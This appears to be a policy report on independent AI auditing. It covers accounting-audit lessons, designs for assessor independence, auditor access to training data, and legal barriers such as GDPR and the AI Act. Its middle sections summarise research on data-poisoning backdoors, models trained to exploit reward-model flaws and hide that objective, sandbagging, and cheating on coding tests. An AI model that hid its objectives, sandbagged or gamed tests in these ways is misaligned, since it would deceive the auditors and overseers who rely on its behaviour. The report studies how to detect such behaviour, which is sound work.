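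A cap on fees from one client as a share of the firm's income would not have helped at Enron. The $52 million Enron paid Andersen was less than 1% of the firm's worldwide income, so Andersen could easily have survived without it. But the partner in charge of the audit had built his career on Enron. Any cap for AI auditors should therefore also account for how much the careers of the people who sign the report depend on one client.

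Andersen's staff had shredded Enron documents, and in June 2002 a jury convicted the firm of obstructing justice. The Supreme Court overturned the conviction in 2005, but by then Andersen's clients had left and the firm had collapsed.

### What Sarbanes-Oxley changed

Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act in July 2002. Several of its rules correspond closely to what had gone wrong at Enron.

| Weakness before 2002 | New rule | What companies and auditors can still do |
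|---|---|---|
| Managers had too much influence over the auditor | A committee of independent directors hires, pays and oversees the auditor | The company still chooses its auditor and pays it |
| Auditors sold consulting to audit clients | Auditors may not provide internal audit, bookkeeping and several other services to them | Auditors can sell tax advice with the committee's approval |
| Auditors moved into senior finance jobs at clients | The firm can't audit a company whose top finance staff worked on its audit within the past year | Staff can move after a year, or into less senior jobs sooner |
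| The same people stayed on an audit for years | The lead partner must change after five years | The firm can stay indefinitely |
| The profession largely supervised itself | A new body, the PCAOB, inspects and disciplines auditors | Auditors can influence or recruit from the body |

Three former heads of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American financial markets, supported making companies change their audit firm regularly. Congress didn't adopt the idea, but the EU did in 2014, and it generally requires banks, insurers and listed companies to change firms after ten years. A new firm has no old opinions to defend, but it knows less about the client and may make more mistakes at first. Gujarat's three-year limit shows that rotation alone is a weak safeguard, because the next firm still wants the client's business.

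### Who watches the PCAOB

The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) is a non-profit corporation that supervises the auditors of companies listed in the United States. The SEC appoints its board. Most of its money comes from a compulsory levy on companies and brokers, so companies pay for the supervisor but cannot choose it.

Its inspectors review a selection of each large firm's audits. The most serious type of finding, a Part I.A deficiency, means that the firm hadn't gathered enough evidence to support its opinion, though the company's accounts may still be correct. According to CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Are the Big Four Auditors’ PCAOB Inspection Results Too Good* (2026), inspectors found such deficiencies in 26% of the audits they reviewed from the four largest firms in 2022 and 2023. The rate fell to 20% in 2024 and 8% in 2025. *Big Four Firms Show Significant Improvement in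 PCAOB Audit Inspection Results* (Ho and Flook, 2026) gives 2025 rates of 5% at both Deloitte and Ernst & Young, 9% at PwC and 13% at KPMG.

Two decades after the reform, about a quarter of the inspected audits at the biggest firms still lacked enough evidence. The recent fall in that rate could mean that auditors have improved or that inspectors have become more lenient. CLS Blue Sky Blog points out that progress usually slows as a rate approaches zero, but this decline sped up.

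The PCAOB's leadership, budget and penalties were changing at the time. Canadian Accountant reports that its chair left in July 2025, apparently at the request of the head of the SEC, and that the government has cut the board's budget. Thomson Reuters' *SEC Chairman Atkins Expects New PCAOB Members to Bring Board Back* reports that the incoming chair had spent four decades auditing at the largest firms, mainly Ernst & Young. Penalties in the PCAOB's auditing cases halved in 2025 to $17.6 million, though JD Supra's *Executive Summary of Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) Enforcement Activity* reports that this was still above the previous five years' average.

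Other evidence suggests that auditors did improve. The decline began in 2024, before the chair left, and inspectors still gave bad marks. Accounting Today's *PCAOB inspection reports of largest audit firms show improvements* gives a 34% deficiency rate for BDO, a smaller firm, down from 60% a year earlier. A second team could settle whether auditors improved by repeating some inspections, much as the engineers in Gujarat did.

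Unannounced checks also have to stay secret. From 2015 KPMG hired PCAOB staff and obtained confidential lists of the audits that inspectors planned to review, which let it revise those files before the inspections. In 2019 it paid $50 million to settle SEC charges over this and cheating on its training exams. Cooling-off rules therefore need to cover the supervisor's staff as well as the auditors.

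### Proposed designs for AI

The proposals for AI give these powers to different people. The table describes typical versions.

| Design | Who selects the assessor | Who pays | Who can dismiss it | Who is liable for harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Auditor hired by the developer | Developer | Developer | Developer | Mainly the developer |
| Licensed IVO or private regulator | Developer, from a licensed group | Developer | Developer, by switching; government, by revoking the licence | Developer, sometimes with legal protection |
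| Liability insurer | Developer chooses the insurer, which assesses the risk or hires an assessor | Developer, through premiums | Insurer; developer, by changing insurers | Developer, with the insurer paying up to the policy limit |
| Government tester | Government | Taxpayers or a levy | Government | Developer |
| Supervised auditor | Developer, from approved firms | Developer; a levy can fund the supervisor | Developer; supervisor, by withdrawing approval | Developer; the auditor can also face fines |

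Auditors rarely have enough money to pay for the damage from a disaster. Brundage and colleagues warn that unlimited liability could make auditors refuse the riskiest clients, who need an audit most. They propose legal protection for auditors who follow good practice, as long as at least one of the two parties, auditor or developer, remains responsible.

### Letting the developer hire

The obvious weakness of this design is that developers can shop for a lenient auditor. Fathom's *Independent Verification Goes Mainstream* criticises OpenAI's policy proposals for allowing this instead of requiring government-licensed evaluators and rules on financial independence. Fathom promotes licensed verifiers, so it is criticising a rival to its own plan, but the cases of Gujarat and Enron both support its criticism.

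Defenders of this design can reply that it is the only one that can start immediately, and that auditors have valuable reputations to protect. Duflo and colleagues found some evidence that even in Gujarat, auditors known for accuracy could charge more. But reputation encourages accuracy only if readers eventually learn which audits were wrong, and heavily redacted reports make that harder. The design could easily be improved by copying Sarbanes-Oxley and letting a committee of independent directors hire the auditor. The White House accord already requires such committees to oversee auditors' findings.

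### Regulatory markets

Gillian Hadfield, a legal scholar, has proposed "regulatory markets", in which the government sets the level of safety it wants and licenses private regulators to achieve it. Each developer must buy oversight from one of these regulators, which compete to find better and cheaper methods. The government withdraws the licence of any regulator that doesn't meet its safety standards. This goes further than an audit, because a private regulator also decides which methods and rules its clients must follow.

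*Liability for Misuse of Models* describes a voluntary version proposed by Dean Ball, a policy writer, in which certified developers would be protected from lawsuits over customers' misuse of the developers' models. Connecticut passed a milder scheme in 2026. Its consumer-protection department may approve up to five IVOs, whose certificates would help a company in court but not fully protect it.

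AI Frontiers' *Don’t Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* objects that developers would usually still choose and pay the licensed body. Competition could then reward leniency as easily as skill. Legal protection would make this worse, since a weak certificate could also stop injured people from getting compensation. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (2026) warns that a badly designed scheme could protect AI companies more than the public.

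Fathom replies that the government can revoke a verifier's licence if its work proves poor. This threat may be too weak to deter leniency when disasters are rare. Suppose a verifier gains a client worth $2 million a year in profit by being lenient, and its leniency raises the yearly chance of a disaster from 0.5% to 1%. If a disaster would cost the verifier its licence, and losing the licence would cost it $100 million, the extra risk costs it $500,000 a year on average, so leniency is still profitable. The government would have to catch poor work before a disaster, for example by repeating some assessments.

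Fathom accepts that a competitive market is better suited to voluntary checks than to compulsory checks for catastrophic risks. It also reports that Anthropic has proposed pooled funding and safeguards against shopping for lenient evaluators. If the licensing body also assigned IVOs to developers, the design would be much closer to the Gujarat experiment.

### Making insurers responsible

AI Frontiers would instead require developers to buy liability insurance. An insurer that underestimates a risk loses its own money, so it has a reason to inspect carefully and charge dangerous developers more. The Institute for Law & AI uses fire insurance to argue that an insurer may also be willing to pay for more safety than any one homeowner would. The owner of a fire-resistant house doesn't count the protection it gives the neighbours, but a company that insures the whole street does.

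CSIS's *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* points out that insurers can't see which models their customers use or whether the promised safeguards exist. Insurance against cyberattacks took about 20 years to mature, and even then insurers mostly priced the risk rather than making customers reduce it. Some insurers want less AI business, and Tech Policy Press' *Why Insurers May Unwittingly Become AI Safety Champions* cites a report that AIG, Great American and WR Berkley had asked US authorities for permission to limit their cover for mistakes by AI agents and chatbots.

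A law could solve part of this problem by making insurance compulsory and giving insurers access to the developer's systems. The harder problem is that losses could far exceed the coverage. Suppose a policy covers $10 billion, and an accident that has a 1 in 1,000 chance of happening each year would cause $1 trillion in damage. The expected harm is $1 billion a year, but the insurer's share is only $10 million, so the insurer has little financial reason to spend more than that on prevention.

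Trout (2024) therefore proposes that the government itself cover such disasters and charge each large developer a fee based on its risk. Trout concedes that the financial incentive fails for risks to human existence, because no government could pay afterwards. Setting the fee would also require someone to estimate each developer's risk, a problem auditors haven't solved. Insurance looks more useful for ordinary losses from AI products than for the catastrophes the Illinois law covers.

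### Testing by governments

A government tester doesn't depend on developers' fees, but it may struggle to hire enough experts. Gujarat's court turned to private auditors because public inspection had failed. But a government might be able to inspect five AI companies even if it couldn't inspect 20,000 factories. Brundage and colleagues estimate that Britain's AI Security Institute already has more than 100 technical staff, while the private evaluators METR and Apollo have 21–50 and 15–20 people respectively. They estimate that the institute's American counterpart is much smaller than the British one.

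Political pressure is harder to avoid. A government may want domestic companies to beat foreign rivals, or may itself depend on those companies' products. Ministers can also replace a tester who causes trouble. Supporters could answer that voters can remove ministers but not a private auditor, and that institutes from several countries could check one another.

Joint testing has so far provided only a limited check. Adan and colleagues examined three exercises by an international network of government institutes and found that the institutes leading each exercise also ran the models. Kenya's institute wrote new test tasks on fraud and phishing and prepared data in Kiswahili for a 2025 exercise, but there is no record that it ran any models. If the leading institutes made a mistake in running the tests, the others might have had no way to notice.

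### A PCAOB for AI

Brundage and colleagues want policymakers to create a body like the PCAOB to set standards for AI auditors, inspect their work and remove bad ones. Such a body could supervise auditors under any of the other designs. It could also assign auditors to developers and pay the auditors from a levy, although the PCAOB does neither.

The PCAOB's recent history suggests the main objection, which is that politicians or the audit industry can capture the supervisor too. Brundage and colleagues would reduce this risk by letting several governments appoint and remove board members, drawing money from several sources, and giving many seats to people from outside the AI and audit industries. That should make it harder for one government to capture the body, but it could also slow the body down in a field where standards may need to change within months.

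A supervisor must also be able to punish auditors without destroying the market. Andersen's collapse left four large accounting firms. When prosecutors investigated KPMG over illegal tax shelters in 2005, they settled for a fine and outside monitoring, amid widespread concern that a conviction would leave only three. AI has even fewer experienced auditors, so a threat to ban a firm would not be very credible. Fines, bans on individuals and published inspection results would be more practical until more firms exist.

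Repeating audits would give the supervisor better evidence for such penalties. Brundage and colleagues suggest having a separate auditor redo an audit with equivalent access. Repeating one audit in five would add about a fifth to what the industry spends on audits. Developers would also have to show confidential material to a second group of outsiders, when outside evaluators have rarely, if ever, seen training data.

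## What auditors can find with and without training data

An auditor who could see a developer's training data could use it to answer at least five questions. Testing the model answers each of them only partly, and sometimes very little.

| Question | Example | What outputs alone can show |
|---|---|---|
| Did test questions leak into the training data? | A coding model scores well because it has already seen the answers | That the model knows certain questions by heart, but not that a test is free of leaks |
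| Are some groups under-represented? | A sepsis model's training records include few children | Whether the model does worse for children, but not why |
| Did the developer obtain the data lawfully? | A developer trained a chatbot on pirated novels | That the model has seen a text, if it can recite it, but not where the developer got it |
| Did someone tamper with the data? | An attacker planted web pages that make a model misbehave when it reads a secret phrase | Very little, unless the auditor happens to try the phrase |
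| Why does the model behave as it does? | A chatbot flatters users because the people who rated its answers preferred flattery | What the model does, and sometimes a clue to the cause |

### Leaked test questions

Developers advertise their models with scores on benchmarks, which are standard sets of test questions. Many benchmarks are public, so their questions and answers can end up in the web pages a developer uses to train its next model. Researchers call this contamination. A contaminated model may score well because it memorized the answers rather than because it can solve the problems.

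Auditors can sometimes prove from outputs alone that a model was trained on a benchmark. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) examines a benchmark of 500 programming tasks from public software projects. OpenAI had GPT-5 question three other models (GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash) about each task over 15 turns. For some tasks, all three reproduced the original programmer's fix or exact details of the task description. Gemini 3 Flash did so for one task given only the task's ID. OpenAI stopped reporting scores on the benchmark and recommended that other developers do the same.

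A model that can't recite a test question may still have trained on it. *Benchmark Contamination* (2026) points out that auditors can't verify that a closed model's training data was free of test questions by querying the model. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) therefore recommends treating "no contamination detected" as a result that depends on the auditor's method and access, rather than as evidence of clean data.

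Auditors can look for fainter traces of training data with statistical tests. One such test, LLM Dataset Inference, requires a set of texts that the developer may have used in training and a similar set that it definitely didn't use. The auditor measures how well the model predicts each text, because models tend to predict text from their training slightly better. The difference for a single text is too small to mean much, but a consistent difference across a thousand texts suggests that the developer trained on the first set. The auditor needs grey-box access to see the probabilities behind the model's outputs.

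*The Reliability Gap in Benchmark Auditing* (Zarzecki, Dubiński and Cygert, 2026) tested this method and two others on 25 models. The methods were right in 201 of 335 tests (60%), compared with about 50% for a coin toss, though "uncertain" results from one method were counted as failures. LLM Dataset Inference did well when the two sets of text were truly alike, but it wrongly indicated that OLMo 2, a model whose training data is public, had trained on parts of two benchmarks. Those parts may just have differed in style or difficulty from the parts used for comparison. The method also missed training on a medical exam benchmark in all seven medical models. Zarzecki and colleagues conclude that statistics can't yet replace a transparent record of where the data came from.

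Even an auditor who has the training data can miss contamination. *BenchMarker* (2026) notes that searches for exact matches overlook reworded questions. A newly written question may share no text with the training data, but the model can still answer it from memory if the data describes the event the question is about.

An auditor who only wants to know how capable a model is can avoid much of the problem by writing new questions. *Fine-Grained Benchmark Generation for Comprehensive Evaluation of Foundation Models* (2026) reports that three frontier models, including GPT-5.4, correctly guessed missing parts of test questions much less often when the questions were newly generated than when they came from existing benchmarks. But to check whether the developer's advertised score was honest, the auditor needs to search the training data.

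### Missing groups and unlawful sources

Suppose a sepsis model misses 30% of cases in children and 15% in adults. A hospital with enough young patients can measure this difference from the model's outputs. The training data may show why it occurs. If only 1% of the training patients were children, adding more children's records would probably help. If children were well represented, the supplier should look for another cause, perhaps in how it defined sepsis in children.

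Access to the training data also helps an auditor decide what to test. A group that is rare in the training data may be just as rare among the auditor's own test cases, so poor results for that group are easy to miss. Casper and colleagues extend this to human feedback. An auditor who knows that the people who provided it were unrepresentative can look for the particular biases the model may have picked up from them.

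Outputs are weaker evidence of whether the developer obtained its data lawfully. Goyal and colleagues note that outsiders can extract training data from a model with only ordinary query access, so an auditor might get a chatbot to recite pages of a novel. That would be good evidence that the developer used the text, but not that it lacked a licence. Even an auditor who can see the training data also needs contracts and download records, because a pirated copy contains the same words as a licensed one.

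Casper and colleagues cite researchers who searched widely used datasets and found content related to child abuse that others had overlooked. The search required access to the datasets. Someone who only queried a model trained on that content would have had little chance of finding it.

### A few hundred poisoned documents

Tampering is even harder to detect from outside. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando et al., 2025) measured how many documents an attacker would have to plant in a model's training data to give it a hidden behaviour, called a backdoor. The researchers trained 72 models of four sizes and added 100, 250 or 500 documents meant to make the model write gibberish after a certain phrase. The attack failed with 100 documents but worked on all four sizes with 250.

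The largest model had trained on 260 billion tokens, the pieces of words that language models process. The 250 documents made up about 420,000 of those tokens, or 0.00016%. Gibberish is more a nuisance than a danger, and *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) cautions that the experiment doesn't prove that so few documents could teach a frontier model to steal data.

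Ordinary test questions don't include the secret phrase, so they don't trigger the behaviour. Having the model write without a prompt isn't much more effective. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) reports an experiment on a model with a backdoor related to Harry Potter, in which only 1 of 512 unprompted passages had anything to do with the backdoor.

An auditor with the training data can search it, but a sample is unlikely to be enough. If the 260 billion tokens came in documents of 1,000 tokens each, there would be 260 million documents. A random sample of 100,000 would have about a 9% chance of including even one of the 250 poisoned documents. An audit at the second assurance level, which gives auditors only some of the training data, would therefore probably miss the attack.

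Software can scan a complete dataset for documents that affect the model in unusual ways. According to *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* (2026), some scanning methods work only if the defender has the tampered data. The paper also notes that attackers can in principle make backdoors undetectable, so no search can prove that a model has none.

### Four teams look for a hidden objective

In 2025 Anthropic ran an experiment, called an auditing game, to test whether auditors could find a model's hidden objective. Developers often train a language model using a second model, the reward model, which scores its answers. Reward models have flaws, such as giving higher scores to answers that contain certain irrelevant details. One group of researchers trained a language model to exploit these flaws and to hide this objective. Four teams that didn't know the objective then tried to find it.

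*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) recounts that three of the four teams succeeded. Those three could study the model's weights and samples of its training data, while the fourth could only send queries and read the replies. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) attributes the three teams' success largely to the training data.

Four teams are too few to be sure that access explains the result. If access made no difference and one team failed, there would still be a one in four chance that it was the team with the least access. The team that failed also lacked both the weights and the data, so its failure can't show which mattered more.

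Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* provides better evidence because AI agents can play the same game many times without remembering the answer. The agents could chat with the model, search its training data by meaning and use interpretability tools, which help explain a model's internal activity. In one run, an agent guessed from this activity that the model recommended bottled water too often, then tested the guess and confirmed it.

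A single agent found the hidden objective in 13% of attempts, and it often failed because it stuck to an early guess. When Anthropic ran many agents in parallel and pooled their findings, the success rate rose to 42%. Both the interpretability tools and the search of the training data were key to finding the objective.

The game may still exaggerate the value of training data. Anthropic used the same game to develop the agents and to test them. The researchers had also trained the model partly on documents that described the behaviour the auditors were looking for, so auditors could find that description by searching the data. If a model learned to flatter people from thousands of slightly biased ratings, its training data would contain no evidence that obvious.

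### Clues that a model gives away

AuditBench tests auditors on many more models, but without access to their training data. Sheshadri and colleagues built 56 models with 14 hidden behaviours, such as a subtle preference for Russia's interests in policy discussions, and trained the models not to confess. An AI agent investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools.

With ordinary conversation alone, the agent identified the hidden behaviour in 35.5% of attempts. The best tool, which was black-box, raised this to 58.0% by giving the model many different texts to continue, instead of questions to answer as an assistant. Tools for studying the model's internals helped less. On the hardest models, no tool improved on ordinary conversation by more than 2.1 percentage points.

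Some black-box tools got the model to reveal what its training data looked like. For example, one hidden behaviour was to give only positive feedback to Anthropic's researchers while treating everyone else normally. The agent rarely noticed this when conversing with the model. Another tool made the model write the user's messages as well as its own, and the model invented users who said they worked at Anthropic. With this clue, the agent identified the behaviour in 14 or 15 of 16 attempts, depending on how the model was trained.

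Auditors can partly substitute a model's outputs for its training data when the developer has trained the model intensively on one narrow subject. Sheshadri and colleagues caution that such training may leave clearer traces than training on a large and varied dataset from which a behaviour emerges gradually.

### When more queries make up for less access

Goyal and colleagues studied whether an auditor with limited access to a model can compensate by testing it more. They varied model access (from the final answer alone to the model's internal activity), computing power, and "data", by which they mean the queries an auditor sends to the model and the responses that come back. They did not test access to training data.

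The experiments simulated an auditor by training a small neural network, called a probe. The probe's size was the measure of computing power, and each combination of the three resources was run 64 times. Some of the audited models were classifiers, which sort cases into categories, such as applicants to accept or reject.

| Audit task | Models audited | Queries |
|---|---|---|
| Estimate the gap between a classifier's average predictions for two groups | 1,650 small classifiers | 4–100 per estimate |
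| Detect when a developer reports the model's response to a different input | 1,500 small classifiers | 1–1,400 per model |
| Detect when a language model is lying | Four models: Mistral 24B, Gemma 27B, Llama 70B and Qwen 72B | 100–3,000 per model |

Extra queries improved estimates of the gap between groups much more than extra access did. They reduced the average error by 4 to 10 percentage points if the probe was fairly large. A larger probe reduced it by 2 to 10 points, and extra access by only 1 to 3. With 100 queries and a large probe, the final answers alone gave quite accurate estimates.

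The gap is a difference between two averages of the model's outputs, so an auditor can measure it more accurately by testing more applicants, and seeing inside the model would add little. Suppose a hiring tool selects about half of all applicants. If an auditor tests it on 50 applicants from each group, the measured gap will typically be off by about 10 percentage points. With 5,000 from each group, it will typically be off by about 1 point.

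In the second task, a probe with access only to the classifier's yes-or-no answers did no better than guessing, with an AUROC of about 0.50, regardless of its size or the number of queries. The false answers had been chosen to look plausible. Access to the numerical score behind each answer raised the AUROC by 0.08 on average, and access to the model's internal layers raised it by about another 0.11. Extra queries then helped, but only up to about 100 per model. A dishonest developer could fake the internal activity, though faking many layers consistently is harder than changing one answer.

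Lie detection fell between these two extremes. A probe trained on 3,000 labelled replies, with no access to the model's internal layers, had an average AUROC of 0.90. A probe trained on only 100 replies but with access to one internal layer reached 0.92, and one with both 3,000 replies and one layer reached 0.98. Thirty times as many replies therefore almost made up for the missing access, and for the Mistral model they could make up for it fully. Each further layer raised the AUROC by 0.01 or less on average. Making the probe 25 times larger raised it by at most 0.035 with 3,000 replies.

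But the probes were trained on cases in which researchers told the model to lie. When Goyal and colleagues tested them on other types of lie, the average AUROC fell from 0.99 to 0.67, even with the most replies and full access. More access or more replies sometimes made the results worse, perhaps because the probes had become too specialised. An auditor doesn't know in advance what type of lie to expect, so 0.67 is probably closer to what such a tool would achieve in practice.

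These exchange rates shouldn't go straight into a contract or a law. The classifiers were tiny, with five inputs each, and a better auditing method might need fewer queries or less access. But the differences between the tasks are large enough to show that no single level of access suits every audit.

### Is black-box access enough?

Casper and colleagues argue that black-box testing isn't enough for an audit. A language model can receive far more inputs than anyone could test, so black-box testing can find failures but can't rule them out. The results also depend on which inputs the auditor thinks to try, and the auditor can't study a safety filter separately from the model behind it.

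They give the example of a chatbot that might tell conservative and liberal users what they want to hear. To show that it doesn't, a black-box auditor can only collect examples of harmless answers. An auditor with white-box access could check whether the model's internal activity differs between the two kinds of user. If a user's politics can't be detected from that activity, the chatbot probably can't adapt to them, and this is much better evidence than a long list of harmless answers.

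*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* is more favourable to black-box testing, arguing that it works on any kind of model, carries less risk than deeper access, and is guaranteed to reflect how the system would behave in practice. That guarantee holds only if the developer passes on the system's real answers. In Goyal and colleagues' second task, the developer does not pass them on, and an auditor who sees only the answers can't tell.

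The experiments support a narrower version of Casper and colleagues' argument. Black-box access was enough to measure a gap between groups, and black-box tools did best in AuditBench. But black-box access was useless against falsified answers. Sheshadri and colleagues also cite another auditing game in which black-box access was insufficient for identifying sandbagging models.

AuditBench may also underestimate the value of white-box access. In one case, an interpretability tool picked up signs of concepts related to programming contests inside a model that cheated on coding tests. This was directly relevant to the cheating, but the auditing agent asked generic questions and missed it. A more skilful auditor might have found the cheating, so the advantage of black-box tools could shrink as auditors improve.

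### When only the data will do

Some audit questions are about what the developer did rather than what the model does, so more skill or deeper access to the model wouldn't always be enough to answer them. An auditor can sometimes prove from a model's outputs that the developer used a particular text, but can hardly ever prove that it didn't. The auditor therefore needs the training data to check any claim that something was absent from it, such as a claim that the developer removed all benchmark questions or used no pirated books. The auditor also needs to search all of the data, because a sample can easily miss 250 documents. Even a full search makes finding tampering more likely but doesn't guarantee it.

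Finding the cause of a behaviour may take much less data. If tests show that a chatbot flatters its users, the auditor could start with the human ratings it was trained on, rather than asking for trillions of words of web text.

An auditor who only has to report whether hiring software favours men over women doesn't need the training data. If the developer will grant just one request, the auditor should ask to run more queries on the software. The developer will need the training data to fix the bias, but already has that data.

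## Legal and commercial barriers to showing auditors the training data

A developer can give an auditor six main reasons for withholding its training data: personal data law, medical confidentiality, trade secrets, the risk of copyright claims, contracts with data suppliers, and security. Most of these limit how an auditor may look at the data rather than rule out access altogether. Patients and people whose words were scraped from the web could be harmed if an auditor saw their data, and they never agreed to an audit, so their protection deserves more weight than a developer's wish to avoid a lawsuit.

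### Personal data law

A large scrape of the web contains the names, addresses and opinions of millions of people. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) covers this information even if it was already public. Searching or reading personal data counts as processing it, and anyone who processes it needs one of the GDPR's six lawful bases.

Under the GDPR, an auditor needs a legal ground to process personal data in a training set. Getting consent from millions of strangers is impossible. An auditor can rely on a legal obligation only if it comes from EU law or a member state's law, so a notified body assessing a product under the AI Act probably could, but an auditor working under the Illinois Act could not. That auditor would have to rely on "legitimate interests", which requires a worthwhile purpose, a real need for the data, and no harm to the people in it that outweighs the purpose.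 Checking a widely used model for tampering should meet these requirements if the auditor works under tight controls.

The GDPR also limits the purposes for which a company can reuse personal data. A new purpose must be compatible with the original one. Compatibility depends on how closely the two purposes are connected, how sensitive the data is, how the new use could affect the people concerned, and what safeguards exist. Checking a model is closely connected to building it, so this rule is a weak reason to refuse an audit if the developer has already used the data, such as someone's blog, to train a commercial product.

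Under the principle of data minimisation, an auditor may use no more personal data than the purpose requires. An auditor looking for 250 poisoned documents needs a full search, but software could scan 260 million documents and show the auditor only the 400 most suspicious. The principle is therefore a good reason to limit what people read and keep, but not to refuse the search.

The auditor's legal role, as either a controller or a processor of personal data, is harder to settle. A controller decides why and how to process the data, while a processor handles it on a controller's instructions. Under guidance from the EU's data protection authorities, for example, an accounting firm is a controller if it decides for itself what data it needs and how long to keep it, but a processor if the client gives it very detailed instructions and no law sets its duties.

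Under EU data protection law, an independent AI auditor will usually be a controller, so it needs its own lawful basis for processing the data and can itself be fined. Becoming a processor would mean less paperwork, but the auditor would have to follow the instructions of the company it is auditing. The auditor could instead write the searches and let the developer run them, but it might still have a controller's duties, because the EU's Court of Justice has held that an organisation can be jointly responsible for data it never sees.

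Some of these rules may change. The law firm Addleshaw Goddard (2026) noted in July that a separate proposal to amend the GDPR was still going through the EU's legislative process.

### Sensitive data for bias tests

To check whether hiring software treats ethnic groups equally, auditors need to know the applicants' ethnicity. The GDPR gives extra protection to data about ethnicity, health, religion, political opinions, sexual orientation and a few other categories. Age and sex don't have this extra protection, so auditors can more easily test for bias against older people or women.

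Guessing ethnicity from surnames can make software look fairer than it is. Suppose the software selects 50% of one group and 40% of another, the groups are equally large, and the auditor guesses correctly for 80% of each. The measured rates will be 48% and 42%, so a gap of 10 percentage points will look like 6, and the impact ratio (the lower rate divided by the higher) will rise from 0.8 to 0.875.

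The AI Act originally let only providers of high-risk systems use sensitive data to find and correct bias. In July 2026 the European Parliament and Council moved this permission into a new Article 4a and extended it to providers of other AI systems and models and to organisations that use AI. All must show that the sensitive data is strictly necessary, and several conditions make an outside audit difficult.

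| Condition in Article 4a | Difficulty for an outside auditor |
|---|---|
| Other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not be effective | The company makes this judgement first |
| No "other parties" may receive or access the data | The auditor may be one of them |
| The company must delete the data once it has corrected the bias, or sooner if the retention period ends | A later auditor can't repeat the test |
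| The company must record why it needed the data | The auditor can check the reasons, but not the result |

Article 4a doesn't mention auditors. A company could hire an auditor as its data processor and argue that a processor isn't an "other party". The GDPR's definition of a "third party" leaves out processors, but Article 4a uses different words, so the argument might fail. Article 4a also makes no exception for notified bodies, although the AI Act elsewhere gives them access to training data. Lawmakers probably didn't intend to take that access away, but a cautious company could cite the wording to refuse it.

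For now, the safest arrangement is that the auditor designs the test, the company runs it, and the auditor receives only totals. The auditor could add invented applicants with known results to check that the company ran the test properly. Secure computing methods could further reduce the need for trust.

EDRi, a network of digital rights groups, argues in its *AI Omnibus analysis* (2026) that the amendments weaken or complicate the safeguards on sensitive data. The concern is reasonable, since more companies may now collect such data while outsiders still have trouble checking how they use it. But without the extension, many companies would have no clear way to find out whether their software discriminates.

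### Medical confidentiality

The strongest reason to restrict an auditor's access to patient records is that patients may stop confiding in their doctors if strangers can read those records. The supplier may also lack the right to share them. The supplier of a sepsis model, for example, often gets its training records from hospitals, and if the hospitals remain the data controllers, it can't let an auditor read the records without their agreement.

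How much patient data an auditor needs to see depends on the question. A table of ages is enough to find out how many of the training patients were children, but an auditor who suspects that the supplier labelled sepsis wrongly needs to read some individual records. In the United States, a company can share health records much more freely after removing 18 kinds of identifier, such as names and exact dates. Even then, a rare disease and a small town may be enough to identify someone, so individual records should stay on the hospital's or supplier's computers.

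Team-NB's *European Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) expects notified bodies to need GDPR-compliant access to manufacturers' data sets and, if necessary, independent data sets for further tests. With an independent data set, an auditor could measure a sepsis model's accuracy without seeing any of the supplier's records. A poor result would be enough to show that the model shouldn't be sold.

### Access for certifiers and a summary for the public

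Notified bodies have the clearest legal right to see training data. The European Commission's text of Annex VII gives them "full access" to the data used to train, tune and test a system, where this is relevant and necessary for their task. This may include remote access, subject to security safeguards. They can access the model itself only as a last resort and on a reasoned request.

The EU puts access to the training data before access to the model. This is almost the reverse of practice at frontier developers, where outside evaluators can usually query the model but rarely, if ever, see the training data. Starting with the data makes sense for face recognition, where a common fault is that some groups hardly appear in the data. It would suit a search for hidden behaviour less well, because that can require access to the model's internal activity.

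The AI Act requires notified bodies to protect trade secrets and other confidential information, and binds their staff to professional secrecy, except where the law requires disclosure. The commercial value of its data therefore gives a provider little reason to refuse them access.

The right may be of little use if the provider built its system on another company's general-purpose model, because the provider won't have the original training data. The amended Act requires the two companies to agree in writing on the information and technical access that the provider needs to comply. This requirement doesn't specifically mention training data, so a small provider may have to accept whatever the model's developer offers.

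The public gets much less, only the "sufficiently detailed summary" of training content that providers of general-purpose models must publish. The Commission's template asks for the main types of data, the large public data sets, and the top 10% of scraped web domains by amount of content, with a shorter list for smaller companies. A newspaper could learn from the summary that a developer had scraped its site, but nobody could use it to find leaked test questions or a few hundred poisoned documents. The Act also doesn't expect the AI Office to check the data work by work for copyright compliance.

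### Trade secrets

Information is generally a trade secret if it is valuable because others don't know it and its owner takes reasonable steps to keep it secret. Showing it to an auditor who has signed a confidentiality agreement doesn't end the protection, so trade secret law gives developers a reason to be careful when sharing training data with auditors, but not to refuse.

Much of the raw data comes from web pages that anyone can read. The valuable part is the developer's choice of which pages to remove, how much computer code to mix in, and how often to repeat the best material. A rival might learn more from a one-page summary of these choices than from a terabyte of the text. Developers therefore have a legitimate reason to restrict access to this information, even when they have little reason to hide the raw data.

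Courts don't always accept claims of confidentiality. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Can’t Shield ‘Sensitive’ Files From Public Eye in IP Suit* (2025) reports that in July 2025 a federal judge refused to seal filings that OpenAI said contained "highly sensitive technological markers" and proprietary information. The ruling doesn't prove that the information was harmless, because American courts presume that filings are public.

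### Copyright exposure

Copyright law hardly prevents an auditor from reading training data; developers worry more about what the auditor will find. In September 2025, Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle a lawsuit by authors. The judge had ruled that training on books was fair use, the American rule that permits some copying without permission, but that Anthropic's library of pirated copies was not. An auditor's note on where the data came from could therefore be valuable evidence for a plaintiff.

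The lawsuit by The New York Times and other publishers shows how large copyright damages could be. PPC Land's *OpenAI and Microsoft ask judge to end 10.8 million article copyright case* reports that, according to OpenAI, the publishers' own experts found its models had trained on 6.3 million of the publishers' works. US law usually sets minimum damages of $750 per infringed work if the owner registered it in time. If each article counted as a separate work and OpenAI lost on all of them, the minimum would be about $4.7 billion. The publishers want the court to count articles, which would cost OpenAI far more than counting whole newspaper issues.

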